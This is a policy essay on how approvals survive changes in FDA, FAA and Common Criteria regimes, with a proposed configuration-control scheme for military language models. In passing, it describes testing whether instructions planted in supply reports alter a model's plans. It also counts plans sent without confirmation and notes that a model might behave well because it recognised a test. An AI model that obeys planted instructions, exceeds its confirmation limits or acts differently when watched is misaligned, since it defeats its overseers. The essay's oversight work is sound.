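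In a memorandum on counter-drone weapons, the Pentagon tried to speed up approvals while limiting when earlier reviews can be reused. Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk and use earlier approvals and test data to speed up comparable decisions, according to a Pentagon release in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. They may also grant conditional or temporary approvals if testing supports a low or manageable risk. A weapon that keeps the same configuration and use needs only one safety review, unless a material change has introduced a new risk.

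If this rule applied to language models, an earlier review would cover an identical installation elsewhere, but would not automatically cover one where someone had switched off a filter or put the model to a new use. However, the memorandum covers only counter-drone weapons, and the release does not specify who decides whether a change is material.

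## Medical devices, aircraft and security products: when approval survives a change

Manufacturers keep changing medical devices, aircraft and security products after approval, and nobody can repeat every test each time. Regulators have therefore had to decide who judges whether a change is material.

### Medical software: approving changes in advance

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again if a change affects the device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For software built on machine learning, that could mean a new application whenever the manufacturer retrains the model. In December 2022 Congress wrote an alternative into law, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorizes both, the manufacturer can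 make the planned changes without applying again.

The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts, which the agency explained at length in the December 2024 edition.

The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and its expected effect on the device's performance. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Typical changes are retraining the model on more data of the same kind, allowing it to accept images from another make of scanner, or retraining it for a particular group within the patient population already covered. The manufacturer must also state how often it expects to make changes and whether a person or the software itself will make them. A change may differ between hospitals if the plan describes the local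 conditions that justify the difference.

The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change, including the pass mark that the altered device must meet before release. The test data must not have been used to train the model, and should generally come from different sites than the training data. The manufacturer has to set the pass mark in advance, because if it chose one after seeing the results, it could always pass.

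The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol deal with the risks.

Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart, was an early product with such a plan. The FDA authorized it in February 2020, before Congress had passed the law, and highlighted the manufacturer's use of a change control plan in its 2021 action plan for AI software. The software performs one narrow task, and specialists can judge whether the images are good enough for a diagnosis, so a manufacturer can write a meaningful test for a retrained version years ahead. The FDA has since authorized plans through all three of its main routes to market, according to Healthcare Dive.

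If the plan doesn't mention a change, the manufacturer uses the ordinary rules to decide whether the change is significant enough to need a new application. If the plan mentions the change but the manufacturer departs from the protocol, or the retrained model misses its pass mark, a new application will probably be needed. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary, describes the same limits in the 2025 edition. Changing the plan itself will also generally need a new application, since a manufacturer could otherwise lower its own pass mark.

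The plan must normally keep the device within its existing intended use, because the FDA believes most changes of use would be difficult to assess in advance. For example, it can judge a proposal to retrain a heart-scanning tool on more heart scans, but it has little basis for judging a proposal to use the tool on lungs later.

The FDA also has a rule that limits gradual drift. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version the FDA originally authorized, unless the agency has since cleared the changed version in a new application. Without this rule, if each of ten updates could be one percentage point less accurate than the version before it, the tenth could be ten points less accurate than the device the FDA reviewed.

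The FDA also recommends that the label disclose the plan to users and, as changes take effect, describe them and the device's current performance, for example in a version history.

### Aircraft: the type certificate

A type certificate is the government's approval of an aircraft's design. Peri explains in *Shop Talk*, a column for aircraft owners, that the approved design includes the drawings and specifications needed to define the aircraft's configuration, and a list of them.

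Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a design change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the company that holds the certificate classifies its own changes, and some companies can approve a minor change before sending the agency any data.

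For a major change, the company must give the FAA supporting data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the safety rules, and certify in writing that it has complied. The rules for engines also limit approval of a major change to the specific configuration that the company changed, unless the company names other configurations and shows that the change is compatible with them.

Another rule determines which year's safety standards a changed product must meet. By default, the change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force when the company applies. But the company may use older standards for areas the change does not affect, for changes the FAA finds "not significant", and where newer standards would be impractical or add little safety. A change is automatically significant if it does not keep the general configuration or the principles of construction, or if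 it invalidates the assumptions behind the original certification. The FAA must consider each change together with all relevant earlier ones.

The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* explains that the rule is meant to make a company evaluate a change and its effects without certifying the whole product again. This makes sense because decades of safe flight are better evidence that a wing is safe than any new test could provide. The difficulty is deciding what the change affects.

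### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 received its type certificate in 1967. The 737 MAX received an amended version of that certificate in March 2017, so Boeing did not have to show that every part of the aircraft met the latest standards. The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward and higher than on earlier models, could push the nose up when the aircraft was already at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail.

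The first version of MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. It needed both a steep angle to the air and a high g-force, and it could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed a handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended it. The new version could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time and no longer needed the g-force signal, so one faulty sensor could set it off repeatedly in ordinary flight.

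According to the US Justice Department's 2021 settlement with Boeing, two of the company's technical pilots learned of the extension in November 2016 and did not tell the FAA group that decided how much training pilots would need. The group still believed that MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and left it out of its final report. The manuals for American airlines did not mention it either. Prosecutors charged one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

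According to the same settlement, other Boeing employees told different FAA officials about the extension, including those who judged whether the aircraft met safety standards. But these officials didn't have a full picture either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in 2019 that the details of MCAS were scattered across many of Boeing's certification documents and never presented as one complete function. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf.

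False readings from a single sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The worst failure would have happened even if the FAA had issued a new certificate instead of an amended one. The training group would have made the same decision from the same outdated description. It had reviewed one version of the software, Boeing delivered another, and nobody made sure that the group reconsidered its decision. The amended certificate probably did make it easier to see MCAS as a small addition to a familiar aircraft, which is why the international panel wanted the FAA to examine how a change affects the whole aircraft.

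Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large airliners must now tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the crew. They must also disclose safety assessments of systems whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic, a requirement the FAA quotes in its material on classifying changes. If a safety assessment relies on a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react, the FAA must check those assumptions before it delegates the assessment's review.

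The act also directed the FAA to improve the process for amended certificates and to consider the aircraft as an integrated whole. The rule on changed products reflects little of this. As of August 2026, it had been amended once since the act, by a February 2024 rule on fuel efficiency. The FAA may have changed its practice through internal guidance, but the written test for a significant change is still the one that applied to the MAX.

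### Security products: the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smart cards and operating systems. A qualified laboratory tests a particular version of a product against a document called the security target, which sets out the product's security claims and the environment it will run in. A national authority then issues a certificate.

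Countries that recognise each other's certificates share a procedure for changed products, called assurance continuity. The main public text is *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB). A new version replaced it in February 2024. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, follows the new version. CSEC's own *Assurance Continuity* (2025) describes the same two routes for a changed product, maintenance and re-evaluation.

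The developer starts with an impact analysis. The developer identifies the certified version and the evidence behind the certificate, then describes every change to the product and to how it is developed. Next, the developer goes through the evidence to check whether each change affects the security target, design documents, user guidance, tests or vulnerability analysis. The developer then updates whatever the changes affect, tests the new version and sends its report to the authority that issued the certificate.

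The authority decides whether the changes are minor or major and records its reasons. If they are minor, the product goes through maintenance, in which the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing and publishes a maintenance report describing the changes. Only the authority and the developer see the full impact analysis. A laboratory takes part only if the developer has changed its own working methods, such as delivery or security procedures, and it checks only those. If the changes are major, the laboratory has to re-evaluate the product, reusing earlier results for the parts that haven't changed. The authority then issues a new certificate, and the new version becomes the baseline for later changes.

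Whether a change is minor or major depends on its effect on the evidence, not on its size. CCDB warns that changing a tiny part of a product can have far-reaching effects on assurance, while a widespread change may have none. Running the same version on a different hardware or software platform also counts as a change, because the evaluators tested it in a particular environment.

Oddly, this approach lets a developer change more of a product without losing the certificate when the evaluators examined less of it. For example, CCDB lists a source code change to a product certified at EAL1, the lowest level, as a minor change, because the evidence behind the certificate isn't detailed enough to cover source code.

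Several minor changes can also add up to a major one. Japan's certification body, IPA, therefore tells developers to compare each new version with both the originally certified version and the previous one. IPA doesn't allow maintenance for new products or functions derived from the certified product.

Maintenance also has a time limit, generally two years from certification, though the authority can shorten or lengthen it. In Japan, maintenance doesn't extend the certificate's expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*. Maintenance is limited because attackers improve while the product stays the same. It covers only the developer's changes, so CCDB provides a separate procedure, re-assessment, in which the laboratory tests the unchanged product against newer attacks.

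A flaw in chips made by the German company Infineon showed why this is necessary. In October 2017 researchers, most of them at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, reported that a software library on the chips generated weak encryption keys. A well-funded criminal who had a card's public key could afford to work out its private key. The library had been in use since at least 2012, on chips certified to a high level under the Common Criteria. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards.

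The flaw was there from the start and the evaluators missed it, so even a perfect impact analysis of every update would have left it in each maintained version. The same would be true of a dangerous ability that CAISI's testers failed to find in a model.

### The three regimes compared

| | Medical software with a change plan | Aircraft type certificate | Common Criteria certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
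| What is the approved object? | The authorized device and a numbered version of its plan | The type design, including its drawings and specifications | A specific version of the product, with its security target |
| Who classifies a change? | The manufacturer | The certificate holder classifies it as minor or major, and the FAA finds whether it is "significant" | The developer proposes, and the certifying authority decides |
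| Who checks the classification? | The FDA reviews the plan in advance but not each change made under it | The FAA for major changes, partly through company employees, with much less checking of minor ones | The authority reviews every impact analysis, and a laboratory retests after major changes |
| What happens if it is wrong? | The device generally becomes illegal to sell, and the FDA can seek seizure or an injunction | The FAA can ground the aircraft and order a design change | The certificate does not cover the changed version |

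The Common Criteria provide the strongest check on how a change is classified, because a developer that wants to keep its certificate cannot make the final decision itself. This takes time, and a developer that releases an update every week would have trouble keeping its certified version current. The FDA's approach is faster because the agency and the manufacturer settle what to test once, before the manufacturer makes any changes. But the agency then depends on the manufacturer to run the tests honestly, and may not look closely at the results until the next application or an inspection.

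Of the three examples, aviation has the harshest consequences for a mistake, yet it suffered the worst failure. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to avoid a crash, but the people who decided on training were in a different group from those who understood the new version of MCAS. Penalties do little to help when the reviewer doesn't know about the change.

All three regimes are also weak at the first step, because they rely on the manufacturer to recognise and report its own changes. CCDB assumes an appropriate level of trust in the developer. The FDA can punish a manufacturer for departing from its plan only if the agency learns of the departure.

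### Does the comparison hold for language models?

An aircraft engineer who changes a component can usually trace what it is connected to, and a Common Criteria developer can follow a change from the source code through the design documents to the security claims. A language model's developer can list the settings and the training examples, but has no design document that connects particular weights to particular answers.

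In its experiment on military refusals, EdgeRunner edited a model to make it refuse less. A developer carrying out an impact analysis of that edit might reasonably have marked knowledge of aircraft as "not affected", but the model's performance dropped far more on aircraft than on cybersecurity.

MCAS was also a modest software change with enormous effects, but Boeing's engineers knew how far the new version could move the tail and which sensor triggered it. Someone with all the documents could have worked out the danger before the first passenger flight. The failure came mostly from poor communication and assumptions about pilots, which better disclosure can address. With a language model, the developer could disclose everything it knew about a change and the reviewer might still be unable to predict the effect.

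The FDA's approach is less vulnerable to this problem. The agency's reviewers can't interpret a neural network's weights either, so a plan relies on tests with a pass mark, however retraining changes the model internally. A similar plan looks feasible for a military model with one well-defined job, such as sorting maintenance reports.

Such a plan looks much less feasible for a general assistant. A medical plan only has to test one intended use, such as scanning the heart. An assistant on a classified network may both summarise intercepted messages and write code, and a change made to improve one task may damage the other. Testing every use is impossible, so the plan would have to name the uses that matter, and the FDA's caution about new uses suggests that the results would not extend to the rest.

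Medical and security products also differ from a military model in who makes the changes. The manufacturer usually makes them and has to answer for them, whereas on a classified network the department or a contractor may change the model without telling the developer. In the three regimes, the rules closest to this situation are the Common Criteria rule that a new platform counts as a change and the FDA's requirement to justify local differences. Both rules still depend on someone reporting what happened on site.

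Civilian regulators also learn from public evidence of failures, which lets people other than the manufacturer discover that an approval was mistaken. Two crashes five months apart led to public investigations, a worldwide grounding and a new law. The Masaryk researchers could study Infineon's keys because part of each key is public by design. Medical manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries linked to their devices, and the FDA publishes many of the reports.

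A model on a classified network has no such public record. The military can still investigate its own failures, as it has long done with secret aircraft, and a good internal record could serve much of the same purpose. But a model's failures can be harder to notice than a crash, because an intelligence summary that leaves out the most important sentence may look exactly like a good one. The officer who relied on it may never learn that it was wrong, or that someone had recently changed the model.

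## What configuration control for an AI model would require

Configuration control means recording exactly what an organisation has approved, sorting each later change by how much it could matter, and retesting where necessary. The Pentagon already does this for the security of its information systems. No public US rule clearly requires it for the behaviour of a language model that isn't part of a weapon. A scheme to cover that behaviour would be new, though it could reuse many existing parts.

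### The baseline record

The record would start with a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that a standard program computes from the weights file. Changing a single number in the file produces a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the weights. CAISI could therefore tell the Pentagon which file it tested without revealing the model or the test results, which partly answers the objection that such records would expose secrets.

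The record needs entries for the other layers too. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) counts anything that may materially affect the tested behaviour as part of the configuration. Its list includes the weights, prompt and classifiers, the settings for generating answers, and the software and hardware that run the model. A military record would also need to cover user groups and monitoring. Each entry should give a version, a date and the person allowed to change it. The documents the model reads through a data connection change too often to list, so the record would name their sources and the rules for access.

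A product name and date do not reliably identify a model's configuration. OpenAI returned a code with each answer to identify the system that had produced it. Ristea and Mavroudis tested this code by sending the same prompt, with the same settings, 11,600 times to each of six model names over two months. Even the most stable name, a dated version that customers are meant to treat as fixed, returned 37 different codes, and the most common code appeared in only 18.8% of answers. Some of the codes may reflect different hardware, so the model's behaviour did not necessarily change 37 times, but a customer could not have used the name to tell which configuration had answered.

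In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine developers and found that none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale was the one described in its safety report. Checking which model is running is easier on a closed network, because the weights there stay the same until someone installs a new file.

The record should also list the findings that officials rely on and, for each one, the configuration tested, the tasks, the number of runs and the tools available. Without these details, nobody can work out which findings a later change affects.

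### Three classes of change

A proposed scheme could sort changes like this:

| Class | Typical changes | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Record only | A new user in an approved group; a switch between settings that testers have already covered | The system's owner logs the change |
| Targeted retest | A new system prompt; a looser classifier; a new data source | Testers repeat the tests that the change could affect and run a short general check |
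| Full review | Retrained, edited or compressed weights; a tool that lets the model act instead of only advise; a new mission | Testers examine the whole configuration and reuse only findings that they can show still apply |

The general check guards against effects that nobody predicted, such as the uneven loss of knowledge in EdgeRunner's edited models. Any change to the weights therefore belongs in the strictest class, at least until there is better evidence that some kinds of change are harmless.

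*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes a similar division for robots. Minor changes may need only targeted tests, while changes to a robot's body, physical authority or core behaviour may need a new evaluation of the whole system. For a language model, the closest equivalent of physical authority is what it may do without a person's confirmation, so a tool that sends an order deserves more scrutiny than one that only drafts it.

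Some developers use a much narrower trigger. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that reassesses later versions of a model if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. The paper objects that a jump in capability may be too large for the existing safeguards by the time anyone notices it. A military version's lower refusal rate might also never lead to a reassessment, because it is neither a new capability nor better performance.

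Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers: a change in capability, a drift in behaviour, and a change to a component. The component trigger is the easiest to enforce, because an administrator can see that a classifier has a new version without predicting the effect. The drift trigger could catch changes missing from the record if someone regularly reruns the same tasks.

Whatever the class, testers should use the configuration that will run. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes this point and also says the final test should be independent of the scores developers used to choose the update. If a contractor tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the best score, that score probably overstates how well the prompt works, and only new tasks will show how good it is.

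### Who decides, who checks and what expires

The team that wants a change would propose its class, since it knows the most about the change. But the team also has a reason to choose the easiest class, so someone outside it should decide, as the certifying authority does under the Common Criteria. On a military network this could be the authorizing official, advised by a tester who understands language models. Everyone who relied on an affected finding would then get a notice of the change. The FAA's training group never got such a notice about the 737 MAX.

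The system's owner would sign to confirm that the record is accurate, the lead tester to confirm the results and their limits, and the authorizing official to accept the remaining risk. The Pentagon already has owners, assessors and authorizing officials for security, and the proposal would extend their duties to the model's behaviour.

Staff can keep using the old configuration while testers examine the new one, which answers the usual objection that this requirement would keep good tools from people who need them. De Mooy wants civilian reviews to end in release by default if the government runs out of time, which protects a company from endless delay. On a classified network, a better default would be to keep the last approved configuration. If waiting would lead to deaths, a senior official could sign an exception that names the untested risk and has an end date.

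A file's fingerprint never goes out of date, but findings about safeguards and capabilities do as attackers improve, and accuracy results last only as long as the work resembles the test. The Common Criteria generally allow two years for maintenance, which looks long for a language model. Six months might be a sensible start for findings about safeguards and capabilities, though no strong evidence supports any particular period. A serious incident should end a finding's validity at once. To limit gradual drift, testers should also compare each version with the one originally reviewed, as Japan's certification body tells developers to do.

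### A reviewed model gets a planning tool

Suppose CAISI tests a model in spring, with and without its safeguards. In autumn a contractor installs it for logistics staff on a classified network. The contractor switches off the classifier that blocks questions about weapons and writes a system prompt that encourages the model to answer military questions, so it refuses fewer requests than the public version. A new planning tool lets the model read unit positions and fuel stocks, draft a movement plan, and send the plan to the units after an officer confirms it. The fingerprint of the weights still matches the one CAISI recorded.

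Because the tool lets the model act, the change needs a full review. That doesn't mean repeating everything.

| Earlier finding | Status | Test before use |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on biological and chemical capability | Stands, if the tool and data add nothing relevant | None |
| Upper limit on cyber capability | Stands for the model with its original tools | Repeat the hardest tasks with the planning tool attached |
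| Refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks | Lapses | Ask legitimate military questions, and others that the model should still refuse |
| Resistance to instructions hidden in documents | Lapses | Plant instructions in supply reports and check whether they alter the plan |
| Staying within instructions | Lapses | Run ordinary planning jobs and count plans sent without confirmation |
| Accuracy of movement plans | No earlier finding | Have experienced planners mark the plans |

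The contractor and the system's owner would sign the record. The head of the logistics staff, who could judge better than CAISI or the developer whether the test jobs resemble the real work, would sign a statement that they do. The lead tester would sign the results, and the authorizing official would decide whether the system may run. CAISI would only have to confirm which file it tested and how.

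If the developer had lowered the refusal rate by retraining the model, testers would also have to repeat the biological, chemical and cyber tests on the new weights. A customer that wants fewer refusals can therefore rely on more of the existing evidence if it changes the prompt or the classifier instead of retraining. Those changes may not reduce refusals enough if most of them come from the model's training.

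Suppliers also replace their models often, which could leave testers permanently behind. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) argues that after an update, testers can often reuse the task definitions, the scoring rules and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow. They need new evidence about the model's outputs when the new version differs materially. The paper accepts that rapid turnover sometimes makes a use impractical. The logistics staff could also skip some releases. Taking every second one would roughly halve the retesting, but the staff would run an older model for longer.

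### How many runs are enough

The most serious failure in this example would be sending a plan without an officer's confirmation. If testers run 300 independent planning jobs and it never happens, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%, as in the accreditation example. This figure is roughly three divided by the number of runs. A 1% limit may not be good enough, because at 200 jobs a day it would still allow two unconfirmed plans a day. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that the same standard takes about 3,000 runs for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000.

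Requiring zero failures in 300 runs also rejects many acceptable systems. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would fail the test about 78% of the time (1 − 0.995³⁰⁰). To allow one failure and keep the 1% limit, testers need about 473 runs.

It takes more runs to find out whether a change made the model worse. Suppose that the old configuration fails in 0.5% of jobs and the new one in 2%. Testers want an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power), and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. A standard formula, published by the consultancy Select Statistics, gives the number of runs for each configuration:

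*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.005 × 0.995 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.005)² ≈ 860

The comparison therefore takes about 1,720 runs in total. With only 300 runs of each configuration, testers would miss this fourfold rise more than half the time. Three hundred runs without a failure can be good evidence that failures are rare and still be too few to compare two versions.

The cost depends mostly on the length of each run. In UK AISI's Zero Energy test, a typical successful attack by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. At that price, 860 runs would cost about $144,000 per configuration. A short planning task would be much cheaper to run, and the experts who mark the plans might well cost more than the computing.

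All these figures depend on the runs being independent. If testers write 30 planning scenarios and make ten reworded versions of each, the answers to versions of the same scenario will tend to be similar. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the 300 runs are equivalent to about 158 independent runs under Kaur's method, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9%.

Repeating the same prompt helps testers judge how the model handles that prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single run gave the wrong label, refusal or compliance, for about 7.5% of prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model. Running each prompt three times cut this to about 5%. However, 100 prompts run three times are less informative than 300 different jobs.

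The test jobs also have to resemble the real work. Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of requests places no limit on the failure rate for another unless there is reason to think the two are alike. Even thousands of clean runs on public chatbot questions would therefore leave the failure rate in logistics planning unknown.

Skilled attackers are more useful than thousands of fixed prompts when testing for very rare disasters. In Kaur's illustration, an expert team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attack by this team is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers on a fixed test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The percentages are invented, and a real team's success rate is hard to know. Testers could estimate it by giving the team a model with a known flaw, such as a copy of the model in the logistics example trained to ignore the confirmation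 rule.

### Approving a range of settings

Administrators will want to adjust a system after approval. Suppose the logistics model has five settings: the strictness of its remaining classifier, the system prompt, the tool's permissions, the data it can read and the amount of reasoning it does. With three values for each, there are 3⁵ = 243 configurations. At 860 runs each, testing them all would take 208,980 runs. If testers compared the other 242 with the baseline at the 5% significance level, about 12 would look different by chance even if none were.

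Testing a range of settings in advance and approving the whole range would be more practical than testing only the configuration in use. Testing a single configuration is manageable, but every adjustment needs a new test, and administrators will be tempted to make changes without reporting them. An administrator could change settings within an approved range and only log the change. The FDA's predetermined change control plans use the same idea for medical software.

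Testers would still have to choose which of the 243 configurations to run. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* describes a method used for ordinary software. NIST's studies found that most failures involve only one or two settings and nearly all involve no more than six. Testers can therefore use a covering array, a list of configurations that includes every combination of values for any two settings, or any three, at least once. *New Covering Array Numbers* (Izquierdo-Marquez and Torres-Jimenez, 2017) examines how short such a list can be. For five settings with three values each, 33 configurations are enough to cover every combination of values for any three settings. At 300 runs per configuration, that is 9,900 runs instead of 72,900 for all 243.

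The saving is less useful for language models than for ordinary software. A faulty combination in ordinary software often fails every time, so one run can reveal it, whereas a language model may fail once in a hundred runs. Suppose testers run each of the 33 configurations 30 times, or 990 runs in all. Each value of a setting appears in about 11 configurations, so it gets about 330 runs. If none of those runs fails, testers can put the value's average failure rate at no more than about 1%. But a particular combination of three values may appear in just one configuration, and after 30 runs without a failure, testers can put its failure rate only at no more than about 10%.

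This matters because settings can interact. Removing the confirmation rule from the prompt does little harm if the planning tool can only draft plans, and letting the tool send plans may be fairly safe if the prompt requires confirmation. With both changes, the model may send plans that no officer has seen. A prompt's effect can also depend on the model, as it did with OpenAI's confirmation policy, so an approved range of settings would apply to only one model.

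Testing only the loosest settings is enough for some kinds of misuse, because a stricter filter cannot give the model new abilities. It isn't enough for accuracy, and three differently worded prompts have no obvious order from strict to loose. Even when settings have an order, their effects may not follow it. For example, EdgeRunner's most heavily edited model answered fewer questions than a less edited one.

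An approved range should therefore exclude combinations that look dangerous until testers have fully tested them. In the example, the official could allow the sending permission only with the prompt that requires confirmation. NIST's rule about interactions comes from ordinary software, and there is no comparable evidence for language models. Testers would still need to rerun the tests regularly, so that they catch combinations nobody suspected.

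### Checking what is running on a closed network

An approved range is useful only if someone can tell whether the system is still inside it. The simplest check is a signed build, in which the supplier attaches a digital signature to the approved files and the network's computers verify it before installing them. This method is well established for ordinary software and works without an internet connection. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a deployed system that goes further. Its loader starts the model only if the weights, the configuration file and the program that splits text into pieces for the model all match fixed fingerprints. But an administrator who controls the computer might replace the loader.

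Hardware attestation makes it harder for an operator to misreport which code and settings are loaded. The processor loads them into an isolated area of memory and calculates their fingerprint. An inspector sends the processor a random number, and the processor returns a report containing the fingerprint and the number, signed with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. The random number prevents an operator from sending an old report, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains. The inspector then compares the fingerprint with the baseline.

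The chips exist, but their use for large language models is at an earlier stage. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google sells the building blocks, but its main cloud service for running Gemini does not offer customers this kind of proof. According to the paper, developers could meet a regulatory requirement to provide it within two to three years. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) adds that the report has to include the model itself, which many current set-ups leave out. A system prompt loaded after the processor takes its measurements could also escape the check.

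Attestation also requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in whoever checks the reports. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that it offers no protection if the operator controls the whole process. The Pentagon would both own the machines and want the assurance, so someone outside the command that runs the model should keep the list of approved fingerprints. More ambitious ideas are still at the research stage. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the safety tests inside the protected hardware so users can verify that they are using the audited model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes receipts that could show whether particular safeguards are in place.

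Logs are the most familiar method, and classified systems already keep them. For configuration control, they would have to record every settings change and link each session to the prompt version in use. The model's administrators should not be able to edit them. A log shows that someone switched off a filter, but usually only after users have worked without the filter for a while.

Cleared inspectors could cover some of the remaining gaps. The Pentagon already uses security assessors and could have them visit without notice, calculate the fingerprints with their own software and rerun a few planning jobs. The reruns would reveal large changes more reliably than small ones. One research tool can tell 42 model versions apart with more than 95% accuracy using eight questions, according to Ristea and Mavroudis. A slightly looser filter on the same model would be much harder to recognise from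 the model's answers.

None of these methods can show how a model will behave. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* compares the difficulty with arms control. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles had an identical first stage, but only the SS-20 was banned, and inspectors could tell them apart by their neutron radiation. Nothing comparable in a model's weights shows what it will do. The four methods can establish that the running configuration is the one that testers examined. If the testers overlooked a dangerous ability, or the model behaved well because it recognised the test, the running model would still have the same problem even if the configurations matched.

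### Who could do the assessing

CAISI already has some of the evidence and could rerun its own tests. But it has a small budget, no authority over military systems and little reason to know what a good movement plan looks like. It would be most useful for confirming which weights it tested and repeating capability tests when the weights change.

The military's own testers know the work and have access to the network. In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that the department expand benchmarking within its existing test process. This would suit a scheme that reruns the same tasks after each update. The main worry is that these testers may not be independent, since they belong to a department in a hurry to deploy new models.

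The Federation of American Scientists also proposes using federally funded research and development centres, which outside organisations run for a government sponsor. The candidates it names include centres at MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The proposal concerns reviews under Executive Order 14409 and does not specifically cover retests on classified networks, but the same staff could do both.

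The Federation accepts that another assessor adds time and expense, but considers this manageable because these centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. It also argues that the centres do not depend on AI developers for money, because their agreements restrict outside work. That is a good reason to expect independence from developers, but independence from the Pentagon is less certain because it pays for much of the centres' work. The Federation's separate proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, would give a new centre a different sponsor, the Commerce Department, but the government would have to create that centre first.

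The developers' own cleared staff know the models best and can often explain why a test went wrong. OpenAI says it already has such staff working with the government. Developers' staff would help diagnose and repair faults, but they should not sign the results, because their employer wants to keep the contract.

The most practical arrangement would probably be for military testers to run the planning jobs and for a research centre to check how they had classified the change and repeat a sample of the runs. CAISI would confirm the fingerprint. For a routine change of prompt, the centre could check the paperwork after installation to avoid delaying it.

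The records could stay classified. For civilian reviews, De Mooy wants the government to publish yearly figures on how many models were reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. The Pentagon could similarly publish how many changes fell into each class, how many exceptions officials signed and how many retests were overdue. These totals would reveal little about any mission, and the department's inspector general could check them against the classified records.
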